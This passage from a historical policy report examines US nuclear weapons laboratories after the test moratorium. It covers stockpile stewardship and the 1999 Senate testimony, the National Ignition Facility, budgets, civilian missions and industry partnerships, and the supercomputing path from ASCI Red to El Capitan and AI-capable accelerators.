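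In return, the president got a public endorsement stronger than what the directors had said. Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said the directors had assured him that the laboratories could maintain the deterrent without testing. When the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs later asked about this assurance, Reis wrote that the directors had said stewardship offered "the best chance" of doing so, provided that support continued. Hecker wrote in September 1997 that the laboratories could not guarantee the stockpile indefinitely without tests.

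### What the directors told the Senate

The three directors testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999, a few days before the vote on the treaty. Tarter was probably the most hopeful. He gave a well-supported programme an "excellent chance" of success but said it was "not a sure thing". He said time was short because most of the people with nuclear test experience would retire within about ten years, and they had to build the new tools and train their successors before then. Browne was also confident, provided the government kept its commitments, but budget shortfalls, extra work and a growing list of defects were reducing his confidence each year. All three worried about losing experienced staff.

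Robinson was the most sceptical. He said that nobody could prove stewardship would work, or even guarantee that success could be demonstrated. The directors had called it the best way to maintain the weapons without testing, but he admitted that this was almost a tautology, because they had been told to consider only ways that excluded testing. He also objected to the treaty, because no one could verify a ban on very small explosions and he did not want the United States to observe one strictly while others cheated. He said his support for stewardship had always depended on the safeguards.

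On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed 67 in favour. The Los Alamos Study Group's accusation that the laboratories reneged on their deal is too strong, because Hecker had put the same reservations in writing two years before, and by Robinson's account the directors had raised them with the White House in 1995. Their testimony helped the treaty's opponents but probably did not decide the vote. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that the treaty was soon found to be far short of the votes it needed, and many senators on both sides were trying to postpone it.

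### The price of consent, or a technical necessity?

Some critics see stewardship as a payment for the weapons complex's support for the treaty. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, described the $4 billion programme this way. Robinson's account of the negotiations fits this view well. So does the fact that Pete Domenici, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded the programme, represented New Mexico, home of Los Alamos and Sandia's headquarters. Reis told senators that "great labs need great missions, and stewardship is just such a mission".

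The technical case for stewardship also had support outside the laboratories. Schlesinger, who opposed a permanent test ban, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that stewardship would be worth having even if testing continued, because scientists still did not fully understand what happened inside a nuclear explosion. Weapons were ageing past the roughly twenty years their designers had expected them to last, and someone had to find out whether they still worked. Browne said that by 1999 Los Alamos had resolved several problems that it would probably have settled with a nuclear test in earlier years.

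It is harder to show that the country needed this particular programme. Mello had argued for simply copying the old parts, and the Los Alamos Study Group found support for this in a 1995 review by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government. According to the Study Group's summary, JASON found that the primaries all had large enough margins, which the laboratories could increase, and warned strongly against changing the designs. In written answers to the Senate, Barker said that Russia was thought to rebuild its warheads regularly, and he suspected that it might end up with more confidence in them than the United States would get from stewardship.

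But exact copies are difficult to make. Suppliers close, environmental rules forbid some of the old chemicals, and the written specifications may leave out something important. Barker quoted a 1987 Livermore report that recommended a nuclear test even for an "identical" rebuild. The laboratory had an interest in testing, but the problem was real. Later evidence favored Mello's side on plutonium, the material that had worried Browne most. In late 2006, after reviewing the laboratories' own studies, JASON reported that the plutonium in most types of primary should last for at least a century. This made replacing old pits much less urgent, though the finding depended on the laboratories' research.

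Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore's weapons scientists, argued in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) that tests had also been rituals through which designers earned standing among their colleagues and came to feel in control of the weapons. If he was right, a new generation needed demanding work of its own before anyone would trust its judgement. Robinson similarly trusted engineers who had seen a large job through to a finished product, which in the past had often been a new weapon or a nuclear test. A small group of curators making replacement parts would have given younger staff much less practice.

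The evidence suggests that the programme was technically necessary, but that the bargain better explains its size and its expensive new machines. The treaty's defeat in 1999 provides a rough check. If stewardship had been funded only in exchange for support for the treaty, Congress could have stopped funding it then. But the testing moratorium continued, and according to International Information Programs, even opponents of the treaty supported the moratorium. Without tests, the directors still needed another basis for their letters.

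Stewardship also complicates the idea that survival incentives push laboratories away from surety. It became the laboratories' main mission, and much of it is surety in a broad sense, since it produces evidence that weapons are safe and will work. This work helped sustain the laboratories because a president needed that evidence, the law came to require it every year, and hardly anyone else could supply it.

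Surety work can also lead the laboratories to want new designs. Robinson (2008), in *Statement of Ambassador C. Paul Robinson*, recalled a meeting at Livermore where a retired general asked how the laboratories could avoid ever having to tell a president that they must test. They proposed a new family of warheads, different enough from one another that a single flaw would be unlikely to disable them all. Congress cancelled the funding, partly because some members suspected that new designs would lead back to testing. Robinson denied that they would. He still could not prove that stewardship was a substitute for tests, although he said that its supercomputers and some other parts had worked better than he expected.

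### The National Ignition Facility

The technical and political reasons for stewardship are especially hard to separate at the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser. It fires 192 beams into a small metal cylinder, producing x-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel until the hydrogen fuses. The aim was "ignition", which usually means that the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers to the target.

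Reis told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the laser would create temperatures and pressures like those of a nuclear explosion, so that physicists could check their computer codes against real measurements. Browne expected it to measure some key quantities more accurately than anything except a test. DOE also promoted it as a tool for astrophysics and a step towards fusion energy. Barker had doubts, although he worked at Livermore. He asked how anyone would know, without new tests, that the laser was simulating what happened in a weapon. Domenici, whose subcommittee had provided the first large instalment of the money, conceded that a distinguished group of physicists thought the country did not need the laser at all.

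In 1997 the laser was due to be ready in 2003. By October 1999 Tarter had told senators that it was behind schedule and would cost more than planned. Livermore completed it in 2009 at a cost usually put at about $3.5 billion, against an early construction estimate of a little over $1 billion. A dedicated campaign to reach ignition failed, ending in September 2012. Computer models had predicted that it would work, so the failure usefully showed how wrong a trusted simulation could be. The laser succeeded on 5 December 2022, when it delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target that released 3.15 megajoules. The equipment drew around 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot, so it was still far from being a power source.

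The directors kept certifying the stockpile during the years without ignition, so they evidently did not need ignition for certification. The laser's other experiments did give weapons physicists data on materials under extreme conditions. Ignition mattered more as a test of the scientists' skill and as a reason for good physicists to work at Livermore.

The laser greatly improved Livermore's standing. Once the government had committed to building one of stewardship's main machines there, it was much harder to treat Livermore as a spare design laboratory, as the Galvin task force had done. In 2022 Livermore announced a result that physicists had pursued for decades, and it drew worldwide news coverage that certifying a warhead never could.

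### What stewardship cost

When Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, his administration promised about $4.5 billion for stewardship in fiscal 1999 and said this would be the baseline for later years. Domenici said this was roughly half a billion dollars a year more than the programme was then getting. The International Information Programs report on the 1999 hearing gives a total of $28 billion since 1992. That is about $4 billion a year, close to the whole weapons budget, so "stewardship" had come to cover almost everything the weapons programme did. Reis said around half of the money went on replacement parts and modernising the plants, so only the rest could have gone on the science that replaced testing.

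Congress appropriated about $3.2 billion for weapons activities in fiscal 1995, when funding was near its low point, and about $6.3 billion in fiscal 2004. The table's conversions of these figures to 2026 prices are approximate because they use a general measure of inflation.

| Fiscal year | Weapons budget at the time | In 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $3.2 billion | about $6 billion |
| 1999 (promised baseline) | $4.5 billion | about $8 billion |
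| 2004 | $6.3 billion | about $10 billion |
| 2026 | $20.4 billion | $20.4 billion |

The weapons budget grew by well over half in real terms between 1995 and 2004, although some of the increase came from security costs that DOE had previously paid for elsewhere. Tarter complained in 1999 that the programme had received less than it requested every year. He was right, but the requests kept rising, and the programme received much of the increase. The budget has roughly doubled in real terms since 2004. New plutonium facilities and warhead production probably account for more of that growth than the science that replaced testing.

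## What became of the civilian missions the laboratories took up?

Stockpile stewardship kept the weapons laboratories working on nuclear weapons. Before and after it began, they also took up energy, genetics, climate, asteroids, domestic security and partnerships with industry. None of these rivalled nuclear weapons as a source of money for long, and several lost funding when a different party took power in Washington. Most of those that lasted either helped the weapons programme or had a sponsor that needed the work every year.

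Oak Ridge, a science laboratory, had already struggled to diversify. In 1960 its director, Alvin Weinberg, won approval to look for large national problems that had little appeal to private companies. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Oak Ridge tried desalination, civil defence, large-scale biology and environmental research in turn, and each shrank to fairly small projects. Other agencies' laboratories were already working in some of these fields. When budgets tightened, the large-scale biology went back to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By 1974 other government agencies supplied only 15 percent of Oak Ridge's money.

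### Energy

The White House gave the weapons laboratories their first large civilian mission, energy research. President Nixon called for energy independence after the 1973 oil embargo, and from 1977 President Carter steadily funded work on solar power, conservation, cleaner coal and synthetic fuels. The laboratories could offer engineers, test sites and experience with reactors. By 1979–80 defence work made up only about half of Los Alamos's budget, 60 percent of Livermore's and 70 percent of Sandia's.

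President Reagan then cut the energy programmes and expanded weapons work, and the laboratories abandoned some of the projects begun under Carter. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the laboratories' defence funding grew by more than their total budgets did during the 1980s, because their energy funding fell.

Two energy projects at Livermore ran much longer, and both used lasers. One, laser isotope separation, aimed to make reactor fuel more cheaply. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, but most reactors need a higher proportion of uranium-235. Livermore's engineers vaporised uranium metal and tuned lasers to colours that only the uranium-235 atoms absorb. The light stripped an electron from each of these atoms, and an electric field then pulled them out of the vapour. Livermore began the work in the early 1970s, and in 1985 DOE chose the method over gas centrifuges as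 the country's next enrichment technology.

The same method could purify plutonium for weapons. DOE planned a plant in Idaho to do this but dropped the plan as the Cold War ended. Livermore's budget for producing nuclear materials, which probably paid for much of the plutonium work, fell from $66 million in fiscal 1991 to $5 million a year later. The uranium project went to the United States Enrichment Corporation, which Congress had created to run the government's enrichment business. The corporation became a private company in 1998 and stopped the project the next year because it did not expect a good enough return. By then the work had cost roughly $2 billion and had never produced fuel commercially.

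The other project was laser fusion. Livermore's physicists had argued since the early 1970s that it might one day drive power stations, but the weapons programme paid for most of the research because small fusion explosions also interested weapon designers. Livermore's laser fusion budget rose from $66 million in 1988 to $90 million in 1993, while its spending on weapons research and testing fell.

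In the late 2000s Livermore's managers promoted a design for a laser fusion power station, then wound the effort down after the National Ignition Facility missed its 2012 deadline for ignition. The facility achieved ignition in 2022, which revived interest, and DOE awarded $42 million over four years to three research centres for laser fusion energy, one of them led by Livermore. The weapons programme spends several times that sum on the facility every year.

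### Partnerships with industry

Congress had been urging federal laboratories to share technology with companies since 1980, when many Americans feared that Japanese and German manufacturers were overtaking their own. The weapons laboratories did little at first because their defence budgets were growing fast. In 1989 DOE's laboratories together earned about $900,000 in royalties on about $5 billion in funding. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was soon earning $4 million to $16 million a year on a research budget of about $800 million. The Office of Technology Assessment cautioned that a government laboratory has to give every interested company a fair chance at a licence, while a private university can deal with the first one to ask.

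The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 let contractor-run laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs, with companies. The company and the laboratory do the research jointly and usually share the cost. The government can pay the laboratory's expenses but cannot give the company any money. The company can obtain the rights to resulting inventions, and the government keeps a licence to use them.

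By the time Congress funded these agreements properly, the laboratories badly wanted them. The Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Labs Seeking Defense Conversion Work Face Hurdles* (1993) described the laboratories as trying to preserve their budgets by marketing everything from supercomputers to advanced materials. According to Veggeberg's *In Hot Pursuit Of Post-Cold War Survival, Weapons Labs Seek Industrial Partnerships*, their partners came from industries including cars, aerospace and textiles.

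The Council on Competitiveness, a private group of business, labour and university leaders, informally polled companies about where they needed technical help. The companies named advanced materials, advanced computing, environmental technology and manufacturing processes, the same areas in which the laboratories claimed special skills. The council proposed that the laboratories spend 10 percent of their budgets on joint projects, rising to 20 percent or more, and that the government stop the programme after three to five years if it was not working. It also warned that working with industry was no reason to keep the laboratories at their existing size.

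Congress never went that far. The table, from GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002), shows how much money Congress set aside for partnerships at the weapons laboratories and production plants. It also shows the number of active CRADAs at twelve DOE laboratories, including science laboratories.

| Fiscal year | Money set aside for the weapons complex | Active CRADAs at twelve laboratories |
|---|---|---|
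| 1992 | $49 million | 194 |
| 1993 | $141 million | 426 |
| 1994 | $206 million | 762 |
| 1995 | $214 million | 1,088 |
| 1996 | $100 million | 1,111 |
| 1998 | $56 million | 838 |
| 2000 | $15 million | 800 |
| 2001 | none | 606 |

Even in 1994, the money set aside was at most about 6 percent of the three weapons laboratories' combined budgets. Environmental clean-up was a much larger source of non-weapons work. It brought the laboratories about $350 million in 1993, compared with about $84 million for joint projects with industry.

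Companies also contributed money and staff time, which brought the value of CRADAs across the twelve laboratories to more than $500 million in 1995. DOE itself spent about $1.4 billion on them between 1993 and 1999, according to Mowery's *Using Cooperative Research and Development Agreements as S&T Indicators*. At its peak, this spending exceeded the budget of the Advanced Technology Program, the Clinton administration's best-known scheme for supporting industrial research.

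Before approving an agreement, DOE required a review at the laboratory, a central review in Washington and then a negotiation over the contract, which together took about seven and a half months on average at four of its laboratories. Officials told GAO that they required these steps because they were used to keeping outsiders away from weapons secrets and because auditors had criticised their supervision of contractors. GAO's *Opportunities to Improve DOE's CRADAs* (1994) records that officials also wanted a central process that would draw attention to the laboratories' work with industry, partly to help justify continued funding. This is fairly direct evidence that budget incentives shaped the programme, in this case by slowing it down.

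### How the money ended

Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995, and some of them called the partnerships "corporate welfare". According to the Congressional Research Service (2000), the new majority preferred to encourage technology through taxes, patents and antitrust law rather than by paying directly for companies' projects. During the same Congress, the House held a hearing on whether companies that profited from joint research should repay the taxpayer. In 1996 DOE closed the headquarters office that promoted technology transfer, on instructions from Congress.

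Once the money set aside for partnerships at the weapons laboratories was gone, Congress expected the laboratories to pay for useful ones from their ordinary research budgets, but they mostly did not. Research managers doubted that the partnerships would help stockpile stewardship or non-proliferation, and they would not give up scarce research money for them. Sandia ended 18 agreements early in fiscal 2000 for lack of money. GAO found that the number of active cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) at the weapons laboratories fell by more than 60 percent. *Senate Report 107-30* (2001) still called the agreements successful and asked for adequate funding.

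Companies that were willing to pay kept coming to DOE's laboratories. Contracts under which a non-federal customer paid the full cost of research at the twelve laboratories rose from 350 in 1992 to 1,527 in 2001. Some laboratory managers thought the subsidised projects had helped by introducing companies to the laboratories. But a laboratory usually learns less from a fully paid project than from a subsidised one, because its scientists seldom work closely with the customer's and the customer normally keeps the inventions.

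### What the partnerships achieved

In 1994–95, Ham and Mowery studied five of Livermore's agreements, each with a single company, and interviewed staff on both sides. The projects cost from under $1 million to over $20 million. Laboratory teams generally could not start work until DOE had approved a project, which could take months after the scientists and the company had agreed what to do. By then the company's goals had often changed. Funding could also run out as soon as the team had a working prototype, well before anyone knew how to manufacture it. In several cases Livermore's staff kept helping informally without a budget.

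Small companies had the most trouble. Livermore's overheads were so high that a small project could buy little of a senior engineer's time, and one company lacked the technical and managerial skill to set realistic goals. DOE's matching funds also encouraged laboratory staff to oversell what they could do and to take on short-term jobs far from their expertise.

Ham and Mowery (1998) concluded in *Improving the Effectiveness of Public-Private Research-and-Development Collaboration* that cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) worked best when they drew on the laboratory's historic missions. Their five cases all came from one laboratory, so they cannot show how common the problems were, and DOE later changed some of the rules. But a larger study by Bozeman and Crow, which Mowery summarises, also found weak results. Across more than 330 dealings between companies and 27 federal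 laboratories, CRADAs were less likely than other arrangements to lead to a product. Bozeman and Crow suspected that political pressure to sign more agreements had produced many poor ones.

Jaffe and Lerner (2001), in *Reinventing public R&D*, reached a more favourable conclusion by looking at patents. They followed 23 of DOE's research centres from 1977 to 1997, counting their patents and how often later patents cited them, a rough measure of an invention's importance. The centres began with far fewer patents per research dollar than universities but had about as many by the end. Universities' patents were cited less often as their numbers grew, while the centres' patents were cited as often as before or slightly more.

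The improvement was real, but patents per dollar probably exaggerate it. By Jaffe and Lerner's figures, research spending at the centres fell by about two-fifths after inflation between 1987 and 1996, which would raise the ratio even if the number of patents stayed the same. A patent also need not lead to a product, and Livermore's licences earned about $2 million in 1997, roughly 0.2 percent of its budget.

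The two studies agree on the importance of focus. Jaffe and Lerner found that the laboratories that had stayed focused had the most commercial success. Livermore had taken on almost 200 projects with industry, most of them small, and officials came to feel that these partnerships were distracting staff from the main programmes. When the subsidies shrank, the laboratory ended most of the partnerships that had little to do with its mission.

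The most important agreement began after the subsidies had collapsed. Chipmakers wanted to print finer circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength than the light they were using. Ordinary lenses absorb this light, so the machines need extremely precise mirrors with many thin coatings to focus it. Livermore had listed multilayer materials and x-ray optics among its core skills in 1993. In 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD agreed to spend $250 million over three years at Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, paying the project's entire operating budget and setting its research agenda.

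Mowery thought this arrangement avoided many of the earlier problems. The companies had the staff to use the results, and the work was hard enough to maintain the skills of the laboratories' experts. He worried that American toolmakers might not be able to turn a prototype into a reliable product. A Dutch company, ASML, eventually did so, and its machines now print the most advanced chips. The research succeeded technically, but much of the commercial benefit went abroad, contrary to what Congress had intended in 1989.

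### Genes and climate

DOE's interest in genetics came from its predecessors' research on radiation. They had studied mutations since the 1940s, including among survivors of the atomic bombs. In the early 1980s Livermore and Los Alamos were sorting human chromosomes by machine, and Los Alamos ran GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences. Charles DeLisi, who headed DOE's health and environmental research, proposed sequencing the whole human genome, and Los Alamos organised a workshop on the idea in Santa Fe in March 1986.

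Some biologists saw this as a job-creation programme. The geneticist David Botstein is usually credited with the joke, repeated in several wordings, that it was a scheme for unemployed bomb-makers. The joke was unfair in 1986, because the Reagan build-up was near its peak and the bomb-makers had plenty of work. It was more apt by 1994, when weapons staff were trying to get into Livermore's genome centre.

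NIH soon took the lead in the Human Genome Project because it had a much larger community of biologists behind it. In the late 1990s DOE was spending around $90 million a year on the project and NIH well over twice as much. In 1997 the two weapons laboratories and Berkeley merged their sequencing into a joint institute, which took responsibility for three of the 24 human chromosomes. Berkeley now runs the institute, which mostly studies plants and microbes. Genetics lasted as a DOE mission, but it moved away from the weapons laboratories.

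Climate modelling lasted longer. Livermore's scientists had simulated the atmosphere since the 1960s, using large computers and methods for calculating fluid flow that weapons work also required. Other American institutions had climate models too, so the laboratories looked for parts of the problem that fewer others were working on. From 1989 DOE funded a group at Livermore that compares the world's climate models in standard experiments, and the group's archives became a basis for international climate assessments. Los Alamos built widely used models of the oceans and sea ice. In the 2010s Livermore led several DOE laboratories in building a complete climate model for the department's supercomputers.

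DOE's biological and environmental research programme funded most of this work for more than thirty years, under presidents of both parties. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the programme by more than half for fiscal 2026. Congress did not cut the Office of Science's overall budget, but a mission that depends on one civilian programme has little protection when an administration opposes the research.

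### Asteroids and terrorism

In 1990 Congress asked NASA to study the danger of asteroids striking the Earth. Astronomers worked out how to find them, and in January 1992 Los Alamos hosted a separate workshop on how to stop them. Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore, was among those who favoured using nuclear explosives. A nuclear explosion is the most powerful way to push a large asteroid off course at short notice, and only the weapons laboratories could design one. Many astronomers preferred to spend the money on telescopes. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro later argued that a system able to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and that this might be the greater danger.

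No large programme followed, but the work continued on a small scale because it needed few people and used computer codes the laboratories already had. Livermore helped NASA model the spacecraft impact that shifted a small asteroid's orbit in 2022. Asteroid defence also gave the weapons programme a reason to keep some retired warhead parts. GAO reported in 2014 that NNSA was holding them until officials decided whether they might be needed.

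Counterterrorism brought the laboratories a much more regular customer. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the government wanted ways to detect nuclear material, germs and chemicals in American cities. The laboratories had already started related work. Sandia had a decontamination foam, which crews used in congressional offices after the anthrax attacks, and Livermore and Los Alamos had an air-sampling system ready for the 2002 Winter Olympics. The White House's first plan for a Department of Homeland Security, in June 2002, listed Livermore among the organisations to move there. Livermore stayed in DOE, and Congress instead gave the new department the right to use the laboratories.

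The department then used the Olympic system as the basis for BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than thirty cities. BioWatch was slow to give results and raised false alarms, and the department cancelled an automated replacement in 2014. Homeland security still remained a source of work for the laboratories, especially in detecting radioactive material, where knowing how bombs are built is an advantage. It is a modest source, since most of the laboratories' outside money comes from the Defense Department.

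### Why some missions lasted

The table compares the missions on the features that best explain what happened to them. The judgements are rough, and there are too few cases to separate the causes cleanly.

| Mission | Steady sponsor | Skill hard to find elsewhere | Useful to weapons work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter-era energy research | No | Partly | Little | Cut after 1981 |
| Laser isotope separation | Until 1998 | Yes | Until about 1990 | Ended in 1999 |
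| Laser fusion | Yes, the weapons programme | Yes | Yes | Continues |
| Subsidised industrial projects | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Subsidy ended by 2001 |
| Human genome | Yes | At first | Little | Moved to Berkeley |
| Climate modelling | Until 2025 | Partly | Shared computing methods | Continues, under threat |
| Asteroid defence | Small | Yes, for nuclear methods | Yes | Continues on a small scale |
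| Homeland security | Yes | Yes, for nuclear detection | Yes | Continues |

A rare skill was not enough to keep a civilian mission going. Hardly anyone else could separate isotopes with lasers on Livermore's scale, but the project ended once its owner expected to lose money on it. Missions linked to weapons work were better protected, because the weapons programme had its own reasons to keep funding them. Climate modelling lasted for decades without much of a link, which suggests that a patient civilian sponsor can protect a mission nearly as well until the politics change.

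Changes of government did the most damage to missions that relied mainly on one party's support. Reagan cut Carter's energy research, a Republican Congress cut the industrial partnerships that Clinton had expanded, and the second Trump administration tried to cut climate research. Both parties supported homeland security work and, for most of this period, nuclear weapons work.

The laboratories' own enthusiasm mattered less. They eagerly sought work with industry while Congress set aside money for it, but their research managers gave it up when they had to fund it from budgets meant for stewardship. The prospect of funding can therefore lead a laboratory to take up a mission without giving it much reason to continue after the funding ends.

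Turpen (2013) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the laboratories and the agencies above them had been too timid, clinging to their nuclear weapons mandate instead of reorganising around newer and more varied threats. She blamed policymakers, bureaucrats and programme managers, and called for a more flexible research enterprise that would give the laboratories the job of meeting those threats and the equipment to do it. The record mostly supports her complaint that diversification stayed shallow. A broader mandate might not have fixed this, however, since the Galvin task force had already warned that the laboratories overestimated how broad a role they could play.

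Defenders of the arrangement can answer that outside work was meant only to keep skilled people available for the weapons mission, not to replace it. The extreme ultraviolet project fits this argument well because it extended optics skills that Livermore already valued. Many of the small industrial projects do not, because they brought in money without adding much to the laboratory's skills. The argument also supports part of Turpen's point, since managers who value outside work mainly for keeping weapons scientists employed have little reason to let it grow into a mission of its own.

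## How did supercomputing lead from bomb simulation to AI for science?

Unlike most of the laboratories' civilian missions, computing was something the weapons programme needed every year, and scientists elsewhere could use the same machines and methods. After nuclear testing ended, the laboratories paid companies to develop computers far faster than any on the market. By the late 2010s these computers used the same kind of chip that companies were using to train neural networks.

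### What a weapon simulation has to resolve

To simulate an explosion, programmers divide the weapon into a mesh of small cells. The computer calculates the density, temperature and pressure in each cell, moves forward by a tiny step in time, and calculates them again. The simulation can accurately represent a crack or a patch of turbulent mixing only if the cells are smaller than the crack or patch.

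Designers had avoided most of the computation that a three-dimensional simulation requires by modelling weapons in two dimensions. With 1,000 cells on each side, a two-dimensional mesh has a million cells and a three-dimensional mesh has a billion. In three dimensions, halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by eight. It usually also requires time steps half as long, so the total computation rises sixteenfold.

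Nuclear tests had made up for crude models. The Livermore scientist Randy Christensen later recalled that when a simulation did not match a test, designers adjusted numerical "knobs" until it did. Those adjustments might not be accurate for an aged weapon, and designers would have no new tests with which to correct them.

In 1994 Christensen and his colleague Charlie McMillan estimated how fast a computer the laboratories would need. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009) reproduces their calculation. It starts from a simulation run on a Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of the time. The simulation modeled boosting, in which fusion fuel inside the primary increases its yield.

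| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulate boosting in two dimensions on one Cray | 500 hours |
| Move to three dimensions (1,000 times the work) | 500,000 hours |
| Replace the knobs with better physics (about 100 times the work) | 50 million hours |
| Finish within 100 hours | 500,000 Crays' worth of computing |
| Multiply by 333 million calculations a second per Cray | about 167 trillion calculations a second |

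The laboratories set a target of 100 trillion calculations a second, or 100 teraflops, because they expected to find more efficient methods. Livermore's fastest computer ran at 13.7 billion, so they needed a machine about 7,000 times faster. They wanted it within ten years, while people with test experience were still there to judge the results. At the industry's usual pace of doubling speed every eighteen months, computers would have become only about 100 times faster in that time.

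The target depended on two multipliers, both of which were round estimates. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999) gives the factor for better physics as 100,000, which would imply a target a thousand times higher, but the laboratories' own figure of about 100 fits the target. Los Alamos and Sandia later confirmed the estimate independently. There was also a scientific reason to want roughly this much computing power. In a coarse simulation, researchers can't tell whether a strange result comes from the size of the cells or from missing physics, and Christensen and McMillan expected 100 teraflops to be enough to distinguish the two.

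### From one teraflop to one petaflop

The resulting programme, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, began in fiscal 1996. Victor Reis of DOE told Larzelere, "The first thing I had to do was to save the Laboratories". He said the test ban gave him the reason to do so, and that "virtual testing" was an opportunity for big computing.

Some laboratory scientists had wanted such a programme before testing ended. Frank Bobrowicz of Los Alamos argued for one in a 1991 paper. In late 1992 Christensen proposed a "Numerical Test Site", which he said would also help Livermore keep its unique role in the country. But Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director when the programme started, recalled being "very skeptical" of it at first, partly because some recent computers had disappointed the laboratory. Larzelere helped lead the programme and Livermore commissioned his history, so his praise for it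 is somewhat less reliable, but he had no obvious reason to invent its leaders' institutional motives.

The Clinton administration requested $45 million for the first year, and Congress provided $85 million. The annual budget reached $747 million in 2001, and the first decade cost $5.2 billion. Only about 15 percent went to the machines. Most of the rest paid people to write the simulation codes and supporting software.

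Work on the first machine, ASCI Red, started with $15 million from the fund for transferring technology to industry, before the initiative had its own budget. DOE justified this by arguing that the computer would benefit both American companies and the weapons programme. Intel built it for Sandia from 9,216 processors of a type sold for desktop computers. Each processor handled part of a simulation and exchanged results with the others over a fast network. Many computer scientists doubted that so many processors could work together reliably, but Red passed one teraflop in December 1996 and ran for about nine years. Early on, it was used to simulate how containers for shipping nuclear weapons would behave in an accident.

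The table shows some of the machines that followed. The speeds for Red and Roadrunner were measured, and the others are theoretical peaks. The prices are the contract values usually quoted, and some cover more than the computer itself.

| Machine | Laboratory | Year | Speed | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1996–97 | 1.3 teraflops | $50 million |
| ASCI White | Livermore | 2000 | over 10 teraflops | $110 million |
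| Purple | Livermore | 2005 | 100 teraflops | $290 million with BlueGene/L |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore | 2005 | 360 teraflops | included above |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | 1 petaflop (1,000 teraflops) | $100 million |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018 | 125 petaflops | $125 million |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | 2.8 exaflops (2,800 petaflops) | $600 million |

The programme met its speed target about a year after 2004, the date given in Livermore's magazine, Science & Technology Review (2000). Its management was weaker. GAO found that the estimated cost for fiscal 1996 to 2001 had risen from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, and that DOE could not say which of the programme's hundreds of milestones it had met. A month later, GAO testified in *Department of Energy* that the department's laboratories had used only about 59 percent of their supercomputing capacity. This was a fair reason to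 question new purchases, although the older machines, even with time to spare, could not run a three-dimensional simulation.

The laboratories also had to check whether the simulations were right. Verification checks that a code solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that they are the right equations, usually by comparing the results with experiments. The initiative was meant to replace nuclear tests, but its original plan included no separate programme for this work. Managers added one in 1997, after weapons scientists and engineers raised the problem. In fiscal 1999, verification and validation accounted for $13 million of a $516 million request, or 2.5 percent. That figure understates the effort, because other parts of stockpile stewardship paid for the experiments and code developers did some checking themselves.

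### How the exascale project joined two sponsors

Roadrunner changed how the laboratories built computers. It paired about 6,500 ordinary processors with about 13,000 accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The accelerators were modified from a chip in the PlayStation 3 games console. According to the Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023), Roadrunner used less than a third as much power per petaflop as a conventional machine of similar speed at Oak Ridge. But programmers had to rewrite their codes to manage how data moved between the two kinds of chip.

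The next goal was exascale, a thousand times faster than Roadrunner. A machine of that size would need new chips and software, and its electricity use was a serious worry. NNSA and the Office of Science signed an agreement in 2011 to work on the problem together. Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne then began buying computers jointly, because a larger order attracts more bidders and spreads the cost of design. Their joint purchases included Sierra for Livermore and its sister machine, Summit, for Oak Ridge. President Obama ordered a government-wide computing effort in 2015, and NNSA and the Office of Science set up the Exascale Computing Project the next year.

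The project cost about $1.8 billion over seven years, not counting the computers. It paid for the unclassified work that both sponsors needed: about two dozen scientific applications, some 70 pieces of shared software, and research at chip and computer companies. Kothe (2025), who directed the project, says DOE invested over $280 million in the six companies, which included AMD and NVIDIA. The companies paid 40 to 50 percent of the cost of this research. Kothe also says that the project had too much reporting and too many meetings, and that many teams found its funding painful at first.

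The most useful result for the weapons laboratories was probably software that lets the same code run on different chips. A weapons code can have millions of lines, and rewriting it for every new computer would be slow and risky. Livermore and Sandia each developed a software layer that translates common operations for the available processor, and Los Alamos worked on another approach with Stanford. NNSA started its part of this work before the joint project and used it to develop new weapons codes.

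In 2022, Oak Ridge's Frontier became the first machine to pass one exaflop on the standard speed test. Argonne's Aurora followed in 2024, several years late. El Capitan arrived at Livermore later that year, about a year late, and took first place in the world ranking at 1.7 exaflops.

### What El Capitan is for

El Capitan now does classified work for all three weapons laboratories. Its main purpose is to make detailed three-dimensional simulations routine. Sierra had already cut some simulations of turbulent mixing from more than a month to two or three days. To quantify a weapon's margins and uncertainties, scientists have to repeat a simulation with slightly different materials, dimensions and ages to see how much the result varies. This means running hundreds of calculations of a kind that once took a whole machine.

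Demand for computing continued past 100 teraflops partly because the weapons programme had changed. In the early 2020s, NNSA was working on five weapon refurbishments and modifications at once, and simulations for this kind of work used a large share of its computing time. The computers that help to assess old warheads also help engineers explore new components with fewer prototypes.

Before El Capitan moved to classified work, researchers used it for open science, including work on a tsunami forecasting system. A smaller companion, Tuolumne, remains available for unclassified research.

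### The technical link to AI

The accelerators in these machines were well suited to neural networks. Training a network mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers, which a graphics processor can do in parallel. Weapons simulations usually need numbers with about sixteen significant digits, but a network can learn with far fewer. Each graphics processor in Sierra could do about sixteen times as many calculations a second in its special low-precision mode as in the high-precision arithmetic that physics codes use. These processors provided more than 90 percent of Sierra's computing power, so the machine Livermore had bought for simulation was also powerful for AI.

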